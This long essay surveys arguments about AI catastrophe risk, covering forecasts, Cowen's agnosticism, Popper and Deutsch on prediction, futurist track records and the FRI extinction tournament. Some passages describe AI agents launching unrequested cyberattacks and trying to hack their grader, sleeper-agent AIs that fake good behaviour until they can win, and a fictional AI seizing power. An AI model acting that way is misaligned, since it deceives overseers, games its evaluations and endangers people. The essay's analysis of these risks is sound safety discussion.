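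People can measure the current speed of AI progress, though not easily. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast by spring. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Redwood's estimate is of engineering speed, while Amodei's claim is about AI progress overall, which faster coding does little to speed up if experiments remain slow.

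METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. METR thought that Anthropic's survey on how people used the model provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the wording of its questions.

### Whether clear warnings come before disaster

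Dean Ball opposed a California AI safety bill because it regulated "almost entirely speculative risks". He wrote that he had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for evidence would mean acting too late. The blogger Scott Alexander compared such objections to opposing nuclear safety rules because no plant has melted down yet. Second Thoughts points out that Ball's view assumes the evidence of danger will be clear well before a true catastrophe is possible.

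The fictional story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the opposite assumption. An AI called Sable starts a plague and takes over the world. The company that built it has done no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and nobody suspects that an AI caused the plague. Kraus finds this implausible, because job losses, scams, autonomous weapons and other visible harms could alarm the public long before anyone builds a system as capable as Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

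Some warnings have already changed minds. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei says this incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, was one of two things that convinced him companies must slow down. But an AI that wanted power and understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so the most dangerous fault might give no warning.

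### Whether helpful AI arrives before dangerous AI

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Alexander bases his optimism on the order in which different kinds of AI will arrive. He grants that an AI able to invent superweapons and kill everyone may be possible, but thinks people will probably first have AI systems that are as clever as the greatest human scientists and at least roughly do what people ask. Millions of copies could work on alignment, or develop vaccines against a virus before a hostile AI could use it. The hostile AI would have to work in secret against people trying to stop it, while the helpful ones would have computing power, data and human assistance. He therefore asks whether AI that can destroy humanity under the worst conditions will come before or after AI that can work out how to prevent this under the best conditions. He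 thinks the AI that can prevent it will come first, but still puts the chance of catastrophe at about 33%.

His case for pessimism is that the helpful systems may be sleeper agents. An AI trained to bake cakes, for example, might actually prefer to make some bizarre sugar crystal. If it knew that people would retrain it for making crystals, it would bake excellent cakes and wait. If many of the helpful systems are like this, their solution to alignment will be convincing, easy to use and wrong, and people won't be able to trust them for defense against a hostile AI.

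Alexander lists six assumptions that separate the two cases, including how gradually AI improves and how people react if they catch a few sleeper agents. Another is how clever an AI becomes before it starts pursuing a single goal with complete consistency. He expects people to die if that happens at about the level of a very clever human, and to muddle through if it happens only far beyond that level. He also asks whether AIs with different strange goals would ally with one another or with humans. For example, the baker might offer to help people against a rival robot in exchange for sugar.

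It also matters how much easier it is to check a solution to alignment than to find one. Newton had to invent calculus, but many schoolchildren can confirm that it works. Far fewer could spot an unusual case in which it failed. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones at all. Alexander is more hopeful because some kinds of proposal are easier to check than others. For example, if an AI designed a method for reading the thoughts of other AIs, people could try it on many test systems.

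The last assumption concerns how hard superweapons are to make. An AI that killed everyone with a virus would soon lose its electricity, unless it already had robots to run the power stations. Alexander thinks it would therefore need either a largely automated economy or tiny self-replicating machines that could build an industry from nothing. If such machines are easy to invent, helpful AI would have little time to prepare, but if they are impossible, the danger would look more like a slave revolt, which people might see coming. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to save time on experiments by running simulations and building faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make such an invention easy for an AI only moderately better than humans.

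### Whether states and companies can coordinate

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thinks researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

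Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, makes a similar argument about countries. If a three-month lead is enough to win, each side has an enormous incentive to cheat on any agreement to slow down. His argument depends on how suddenly AI ability rises. If progress is gradual, a three-month lead is worth much less, and an agreement is easier to keep.

There has been some movement towards cooperation. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies joined Amodei when he called for slower development in September. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Both are weak evidence that companies or states would give up a lead, because endorsing a slowdown or using a hotline is a much smaller sacrifice.

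Predictions about coordination, unlike predictions about what training does to a network, can also change the outcome. If every government believes no agreement can work, none will try to negotiate one. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

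In March 2023 Anthropic declined to choose between an optimistic and a pessimistic view. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that even the near-term behaviour of AI systems was very difficult to predict, and described three kinds of scenario:

- **Optimistic:** existing techniques, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, are already largely sufficient for alignment.
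- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

The company planned research that would help most in the intermediate scenarios, and promised to "sound the alarm" if the evidence pointed to a pessimistic one. It warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI existed. It therefore said people should act as if they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had enough evidence that they were not.

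Anthropic and its staff have since said more about the odds without ruling out any of the three. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that misalignment is a real risk but not inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, and that humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. In April the company amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that certain passages covered only failures like those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks".

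Hubinger sounded less hopeful in September, when he put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Stanciuc quotes him as adding that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to."

In November Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. Amodei explains how careful training, inspection and restraint could reduce the risk, but doesn't show that they would reduce it enough. The promise to stop also depends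 on the company recognising a pessimistic scenario, which by its own account might look like an optimistic one.

### What people could learn in time

Evidence can tell two scenarios apart only if it is more likely in one than in the other. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a new AI has a hidden hostile goal. If such an AI would behave perfectly until it could win, then years of good behaviour are just as likely with the hidden goal as without it, and your estimate should stay at 30%.

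Suppose researchers have a tool that reads the AI's internal activity. It detects 60% of hidden goals and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless systems. A clean result would lower your estimate from 30% to about 15%, and an alarm would raise it to about 84%. These figures are invented, and in practice the tool's accuracy would also be uncertain. Hubinger suggests testing such tools on "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a fault. He thinks a more capable AI may well get better at acting aligned in a test, but sees less reason to expect it to get better at not thinking about the deception.

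Several of the unknowns can be investigated before anyone builds superintelligence. Researchers can measure how fast AI improves, test whether training on long tasks makes weaker models seek power, and find out how often experts can spot a flawed alignment proposal. Governments can find out whether other governments keep small agreements. A clear warning sign would show that at least some dangers are visible early, but the lack of one could mean either that there is no danger or that the AI is hiding it.

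We may learn other facts only when the outcome arrives. No safe test can fully show what an AI will do when it really could take over, or whether people could stop it. If ability rises gradually, tests on slightly weaker systems should still be a good guide, but a sudden jump would make them much less useful. Even a good outcome wouldn't reveal what the odds had been, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the gun was empty.

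Getting the evidence can also be dangerous. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, so safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models. It admitted that this could speed up the dangerous technology. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two to study them before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

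## What the history of technology shows about long-range prediction

In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), Tyler Cowen argues that it is a mistake to debate AI's long-run outcome premise by premise, because people have always failed to foresee what a radical new technology would do. He writes that nobody at the beginning of printing or the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes to come. The printing press helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. It also contributed to Europe's wars of religion and later spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen would still choose to have the printing press "in a heartbeat".

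He concludes that the right response to predictions of catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. In his view, people can predict the short-term effects of such a technology, though not very well, but nobody can predict the medium or long term. He thinks people who keep arguing about the far future talk themselves into an illusion of predictability, and into pessimism, because destruction is easy to describe. He still supports alignment work and has funded some of it.

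Cowen expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground. Nearly all living Americans have known only physical safety and slow technological change. He thinks the slow change is ending whatever anyone does, and that the safety may be ending too. That leaves the question of whether people get something in return for the upheaval. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" because AI could make intelligence cheap, help with other dangers to humanity and prolong American leadership, whereas waiting might mean that China builds it first.

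Cowen offers printing and fossil fuels as examples without examining what people at the time predicted. He is probably right that people could not foresee the consequences of either in its first decades, but they did learn to foresee some of them later. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees. That was more than a century after factories began to run on coal, but well before most of the warming. Arrhenius expected the change to take centuries and thought it would be beneficial.

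### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander agrees that it may well be fine, and objects only to treating our ignorance as a reason to believe it will be.

He asks readers to imagine that astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what would happen, and that uncertainty would not reassure anyone.

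Cowen says nobody can predict the long run. He doesn't write "therefore it will be fine", but he makes two long-run predictions when he writes that he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably and calls extinction a "distant possibility". Alexander asks whether "distant" means 33%, 5–10% or 1%, and suspects that Cowen chose a phrase that suggests both "not zero" and "don't worry about it".

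An estimate of extinction risk based on counting possible futures depends on how many futures someone lists. Cowen writes that extinction is a distant possibility "just like every other future". If there are 100 possible futures and extinction is one of them, it might seem to have a 1% chance. Alexander applies the same reasoning to the starship. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, they might be long dead, or they might kill everyone. Someone who listed 200 possibilities instead of 100 would halve the estimated risk without learning anything about the aliens.

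The same trick can also make extinction look more likely. Suppose a list has 99 harmless scenarios and one in which the aliens kill everyone, and someone splits the last into 50 versions, in which the aliens use germs, use lasers, kill everyone by accident while landing, and so on. If all 149 scenarios are equally likely, the chance of extinction is now 50 in 149, or about 34%. Cowen is right that any one detailed story about AI is unlikely, but the probability of extinction is the sum of the probabilities of all the stories that end in it.

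Another mistake is to treat anything unproven as impossible. Alexander's example is the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. This was true because nobody had yet studied the question, but other people took it as evidence that the virus couldn't spread that way.

Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance is no better than counting scenarios. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. But if bloxors must be exactly one of greeblic, mimsy or frumious, and you know nothing about which, you have as much reason to say one in three. He is more convincing when he says that anyone with a different number needs a specific argument for it.

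### Inventions and successor species

An agnostic could instead appeal to past cases. Alexander imagines someone pointing out that none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture killed everyone. He answers with a different reference class, the cases in which an intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*. He says this has happened about a dozen times, and each time the new species wiped out the old.

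A formula by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much depends on this choice. If something has happened in *s* of *n* past cases and you know nothing else, the formula puts the probability that it happens in the next case at (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With no extinctions in a hundred inventions, the probability of extinction next time is 1/102, or about 1%. With twelve extinctions in twelve successions, it is 13/14, or about 93%.

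Neither class is a good match for AI. People operated every earlier invention, whereas AI agents can already carry out long tasks without anyone directing each step. A count of past inventions also can't include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to do the counting. Among the successor species, fossils of *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* overlap by hundreds of thousands of years, and in some of Alexander's dozen cases the older population may have gradually evolved into the newer one rather than been wiped out by it. No earlier species designed its successor or could test it first.

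People on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and Alexander agrees that the only way to win is not to play. That goes a little too far, since past cases can at least suggest what to look for. But deciding whether AI is more like a printing press or a new species requires knowing what goals it will have, how capable it will be and whether people can correct it, the same facts that the deductive arguments lack.

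### Whether to go ahead anyway

Cowen could argue for going ahead without assuming that AI is safe. If nobody can tell whether building AI now would be more dangerous than building it in ten years, the two unknown risks would cancel out, and the benefits of having AI sooner would be reason enough to build it now.

This works only if delay makes no difference to the risk, and even a small difference could matter a great deal. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% if companies go at full speed and 9% if they take five more years. With a world population of about eight billion, the delay would save 80 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die each year, or 300 million in five years. If earlier AI would have prevented more than about a quarter of those deaths, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a far longer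 delay for the same one-point reduction. The risk figures are invented, but anyone choosing between speed and delay has to guess at such numbers, and a radical agnostic says that nobody can.

Waiting also leaves more choices open, because a society that delays AI can still develop it later, while extinction is irreversible. Cowen is right that the world won't stand still, but society can slow AI development without stopping it. Even if it must eventually go ahead, it can still check for dangers first.

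The rest of the argument is that nobody could usefully slow AI down. In 2023 Cowen wrote that he didn't think any options for international cooperation were available, since governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. If he is right, slowing down in America would mainly help China, and going ahead might be the better choice even if the risk were high. That claim is a forecast about politics over the next decade or so, the kind of medium-term forecast he says nobody is good at.

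### Popper on future knowledge

Cowen tells readers that at some point their "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" should pull them away from worrying about extinction. Karl Popper, the Austrian-British philosopher of science, believed he could show by logic alone that nobody can predict the course of history. His target was "historicism", the idea that social scientists should discover the laws of history and use them to foretell what comes next. He had Marxism particularly in mind, and dedicated his book to the victims of fascist and communist belief in such laws. He summarised the argument in a preface of 1957, reprinted in *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972), the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*:

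1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can support predictions in the way that theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper thought this step was convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, we can't know today what we will only find out tomorrow. He admitted that this reasoning was not a proof and said he had given one elsewhere. That proof shows that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, because it would finish the prediction only after it had the results. He held that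 this was also true of a whole society of predictors.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short version of the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows them now. The article compares this to a teacher telling a class that they can't know the right answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article also points out that people can foresee a discovery in outline, as some did early in the twentieth century when they predicted television without knowing how to build one.

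Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* points out that Popper allowed predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions, and that he ruled out historical predictions only so far as new knowledge might affect the events. Some of his admirers claim more. Routledge's page for his book quotes the journalist Samuel Brittan, who wrote that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". The historian Peter Turchin, whom Forest also quotes, makes a distinction similar to Popper's. He tests mathematical models of social change against historical data, which he calls scientific prediction, and reserves "prophecy" for unconditional statements about what will happen.

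Popper's argument doesn't rule out Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, because it is conditional on someone building superintelligence with present techniques and so specifies what the builders know. But turning it into an unconditional p(doom) requires a view on whether researchers will discover how to align a superintelligence before anyone builds one, which is a prediction about the growth of knowledge. Popper's argument counts equally against pessimists who are sure researchers won't find out in time and optimists who are sure they will.

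### Prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, has developed Popper's idea further. In *Against Bayesianism* (Walker and Deutsch), an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, he imagines someone in 1900 trying to forecast how the world would produce energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, so the forecast would have left out nuclear power. If the forecaster had somehow known about nuclear power, he might have concluded that people would give up fossil fuels by the middle of the century and that the climate would never warm. He would still have been wrong, because he could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed nuclear energy.

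Experts can also misjudge the future of their own field. Zender notes that in 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said scientists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws of physics. Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within a few decades.

Deutsch considers a prediction legitimate if it follows from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to change while still accounting for the facts. He calls anything beyond that prophecy. We can predict the orbit of Mars because we understand gravity, though this assumes that nobody will learn how to move Mars and want to. One of his favourite examples comes from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne reasoned that icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and the southern seas have far more icebergs than the northern ones,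 so there must be a southern continent.

A good explanation can sometimes support longer-range predictions than Cowen allows. In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* His answer was no, and Deutsch praises him for explaining why the system could not last. It collapsed in 1991, though without the war with China that Amalrik had expected to bring it down. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise claim to know how AI development will end without knowing the path it will take. But people remember Amalrik because he turned out to be right about the collapse. He could also study a state that had existed for half a century, whereas nobody has studied a superintelligence.

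Deutsch rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, although he accepts calculated odds for asteroids with known orbits. But he tells the writer Sam Harris in *Finding Our Way* (Harris and Deutsch) that neither civilisation nor our species is guaranteed to survive. He expects people to solve their problems if they keep learning, but they might not learn fast enough.

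Deutsch opposes slowing down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where most are white and harmless but a black one would destroy civilisation. Deutsch replies that each white ball reduces the number of black ones, because basic knowledge protects people against dangers they haven't thought of yet. He also points out that several other human species could make fires and tools, and all of them are extinct. Nearly all past civilisations have fallen too, none of them because it had too much science, and he thinks a little more knowledge of hygiene or farming would have saved them.

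No civilisation before the twentieth century had enough science to destroy itself, so only the eighty or so years since the first atomic bombs can serve as a reference class for whether science can do so. Deutsch may be right that new knowledge usually makes people safer, but some discoveries may not, and the order of discoveries may matter. A pessimist would say it is safer to learn how to align a superintelligence before learning how to build one.

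Deutsch also finds it hard to keep to his own rule. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists the points of a talk in which Deutsch called artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable, but very hard and with no sign of being imminent. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. Since nobody yet knows how to make it, calling it inevitable is a prediction about the growth of knowledge.

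### How old forecasts turned out

Cowen has challenged long-range forecasters to show how well earlier thinkers predicted the future, without picking only those who became famous for being right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, took up the challenge in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). He asked the firm Arb Research to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, who were famous for their stories rather than their forecasts. Arb collected 475 files containing about a third of their nonfiction, extracted hundreds of predictions, and graded each for whether it came true and how hard it had been to foresee. Karnofsky looked at the predictions that reached at least 30 years ahead.

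Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including some that were detailed and far from obvious. Clarke did about as well, but his predictions were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35% right, and some of those were easy, such as the prediction that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky thinks these results are respectable given how little effort the writers put in, and that careful forecasts about AI deserve more trust. But he admits that nobody knows what a good score would be. That depends on how hard the predictions were to get right.

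The programmer Dan Luu came to a much harsher conclusion in *Futurist predictions*. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old and clear enough. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor famous for his forecasts about computers, got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luu also takes these results as evidence against today's attempts to forecast the far future.

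In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory assessed 81 predictions by specialists about ground warfare in 2020. The predictions came from five sources from the 1990s and around 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many targets on the ground. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also cite a study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14% of technology forecasts reaching more than ten years ahead succeeded.

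| Who checked | Whose forecasts | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, with Arb | Three science fiction writers, 30 or more years ahead | Graders judged that it came true | About 50%, 50% and 35% |
| Luu | Well-known futurists | Luu judged that it came true | 3–10% |
| Kott and Perconti | Writers on military technology, about 20–30 years ahead | A tested system existed, or was on sale or in use | 76% |
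| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasters, more than ten years ahead | It happened close to the forecast year | 14% |

Much of the difference comes from how the forecasts were scored. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 as a success only if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti didn't penalise a forecast if the technology arrived early, or consider whether it was widely used. They also left out vague predictions, and deleted qualifications such as "if research goes well", which probably made the forecasters look bolder than they were.

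Graders can also disagree sharply about the same predictions. Peter Diamandis, a business associate of Kurzweil's, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu graded the same list and got 7%. A reader of Karnofsky's essay on LessWrong found that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

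Computing seems to be easier to forecast than most things. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns and armour. They cite a similar result from Richard Albright, who checked predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright thought this was because computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful for years, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This gives some support to forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

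None of these results shows that anyone can predict what a technology will do to society in the long run. Kott and Perconti scored only predictions about equipment, and deliberately left out those about how armies would fight. *Futurism's Track Record* gives one reader's impressions of a great many old predictions. It reports that futurists were much better than educated opinion at seeing what would become technically possible, but that they often expected it too soon and showed little ability to foresee its long-term social consequences. If that is right, Cowen is too pessimistic about predicting machines but mostly right to be pessimistic about predicting their effects.

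The studies also don't count developments that forecasters failed to predict. Someone who made ten correct predictions in 1990 but didn't foresee the web would have a perfect score. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, since an army can suffer as badly from a weapon it never imagined as from the absence of one it expected to have.

Luu found that the worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything and never examined their past mistakes. The better ones knew their subject in depth. Luu chose the better forecasters from memory, so the comparison is weak, but it should worry anyone in the AI dispute who relies on a single idea, such as that only a narrow range of goals is good or that past inventions proved harmless.

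### Exponentials and S-curves

Kurzweil's central idea was exponential growth. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy each year, and that within a decade it would be adding more than a year each year, so people's remaining lifespan would stop shrinking. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, much of it from poor countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his predicted date to 2029.

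It is hard to tell in advance whether a rapid trend will continue, because the early data can't show whether there is a ceiling or where it is. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 and grows at the same rate at first, but follows an S-curve that can never exceed 1,000. After five years the first has reached 32 and the second 31, a difference that would be hard to detect. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and 506, and after thirteen at 8,192 and 891.

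In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, leave aside whether AI will be good or bad and ask why some people are sure it will transform society. They call these people "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". In their view, the two camps differ less about the technology than in their assumptions about three broader matters: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation speeds up, holds steady or stalls as each new problem becomes harder to solve.

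Confident predictions of accelerating progress are older than computers. By 1909 the American historian Henry Adams had extrapolated from the growth of coal output to conclude that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called it inevitable that technology would carry humanity past a point beyond which nobody could foresee events. Like the later "easy call", his claim was more confident about what would happen than about how.

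The skeptics have made similar mistakes. The physicist Theodore Modis has spent decades fitting S-curves to all kinds of growth and thinks Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. In 2005 Modis used an S-curve to estimate that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now above 90%.

Fisher and Severini think transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, because they have to show that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history keeps to its long-run patterns, and that progress will stay exponential. Transformationalists need to show less than this. Steady progress would also produce very capable AI, only later, and a machine that does most of the world's work will transform society whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. Some of the paper's doubts have also become less plausible since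 January 2025. One was that AI trained on human behaviour would only imitate people and so could not help to improve itself, but AI now does this. How far it can go in improving itself is still unknown.

Fisher and Severini's warning about races has held up better. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first.

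## Numerical forecasts of catastrophe and how far they can be trusted

Most of the old futurists described what they expected without saying how likely it was. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how people can forecast better, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants estimated how likely AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers were to kill a large part of humanity or all of it. They included 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI.

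Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, describes the four stages of the tournament in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. Then superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams. Next, the organisers combined these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation, and FRI paid cash prizes to those whose comments their teammates voted most useful.

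The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Neither definition covers a permanent loss of control in which nearly everyone survives, so someone who feared that outcome most could give low probabilities for both.

Tournaments normally reward accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay anyone. For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the others will say and earn more the closer they come. If everyone else is trying hard to find the right answer, the best way to predict their forecasts should be to try hard too. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* on questions whose answers they could check, and the forecasts were as accurate as those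 made under ordinary scoring. But the method also rewards people for sharing the others' mistakes. Three months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had themselves warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are badly suited to such extreme risks because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

### What the forecasters expected

| AI risk | AI experts | Superforecasters |
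|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030, median | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050, median | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100, lower quartile | 0.25% | Close to 0% |
| Extinction by 2100, median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by 2100, upper quartile | 12% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, median | 12% | 2.13% |

The medians come from an account of the AI forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and Rose Hadshar. The quartiles come from FRI's graph, as reported in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). A quarter of each group gave a figure at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter gave one at or above the upper quartile.

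The typical AI expert thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did, but individuals differed far more. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts 163 of the forecasts for AI into yearly risks, leaving out answers of exactly zero. These imply that one forecaster in twenty put the total risk by 2100 at about one in a million or less, and one in twenty put it at 37% or more. The highest answer was about 92%.

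In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander wrote that the design was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, in the hope that both groups would reach good predictions they could agree on. Four months of argument did little to produce agreement. The AI experts' median forecast fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger isn't sure that persuasion caused even these changes, because people were also reacting to the news.

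The format may be partly to blame. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waiting so long for comments that he had forgotten his reasoning. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried the others would be.

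The people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to forecast less danger. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median forecast of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. However, that group was only five people, and an expert who thinks like a superforecaster will find superforecasters easier to predict.

Doubts about whether AI would become powerful explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimates. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked superforecasters and AI experts to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Some teams had argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk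 from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is.

Both groups still gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters. A superforecaster could put the risk well below 1% and still think too few people were working on it.

### How much the form of the question matters

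FRI also asked several hundred members of the public the same questions. Their median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the two tournament groups. FRI then showed the same people the known odds of eight or ten other events, many of them rare, and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest number left.

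Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put her p(doom) at about 15%. Most people have little practice at telling a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance. Superforecasters have much more practice with probabilities, and many AI experts had already settled on a number, so examples would probably affect both groups less. But as of 2024, FRI had not tried the experiment on either group. Even an effect 600 times weaker would reduce the superforecasters' 0.38% to about one in 260,000.

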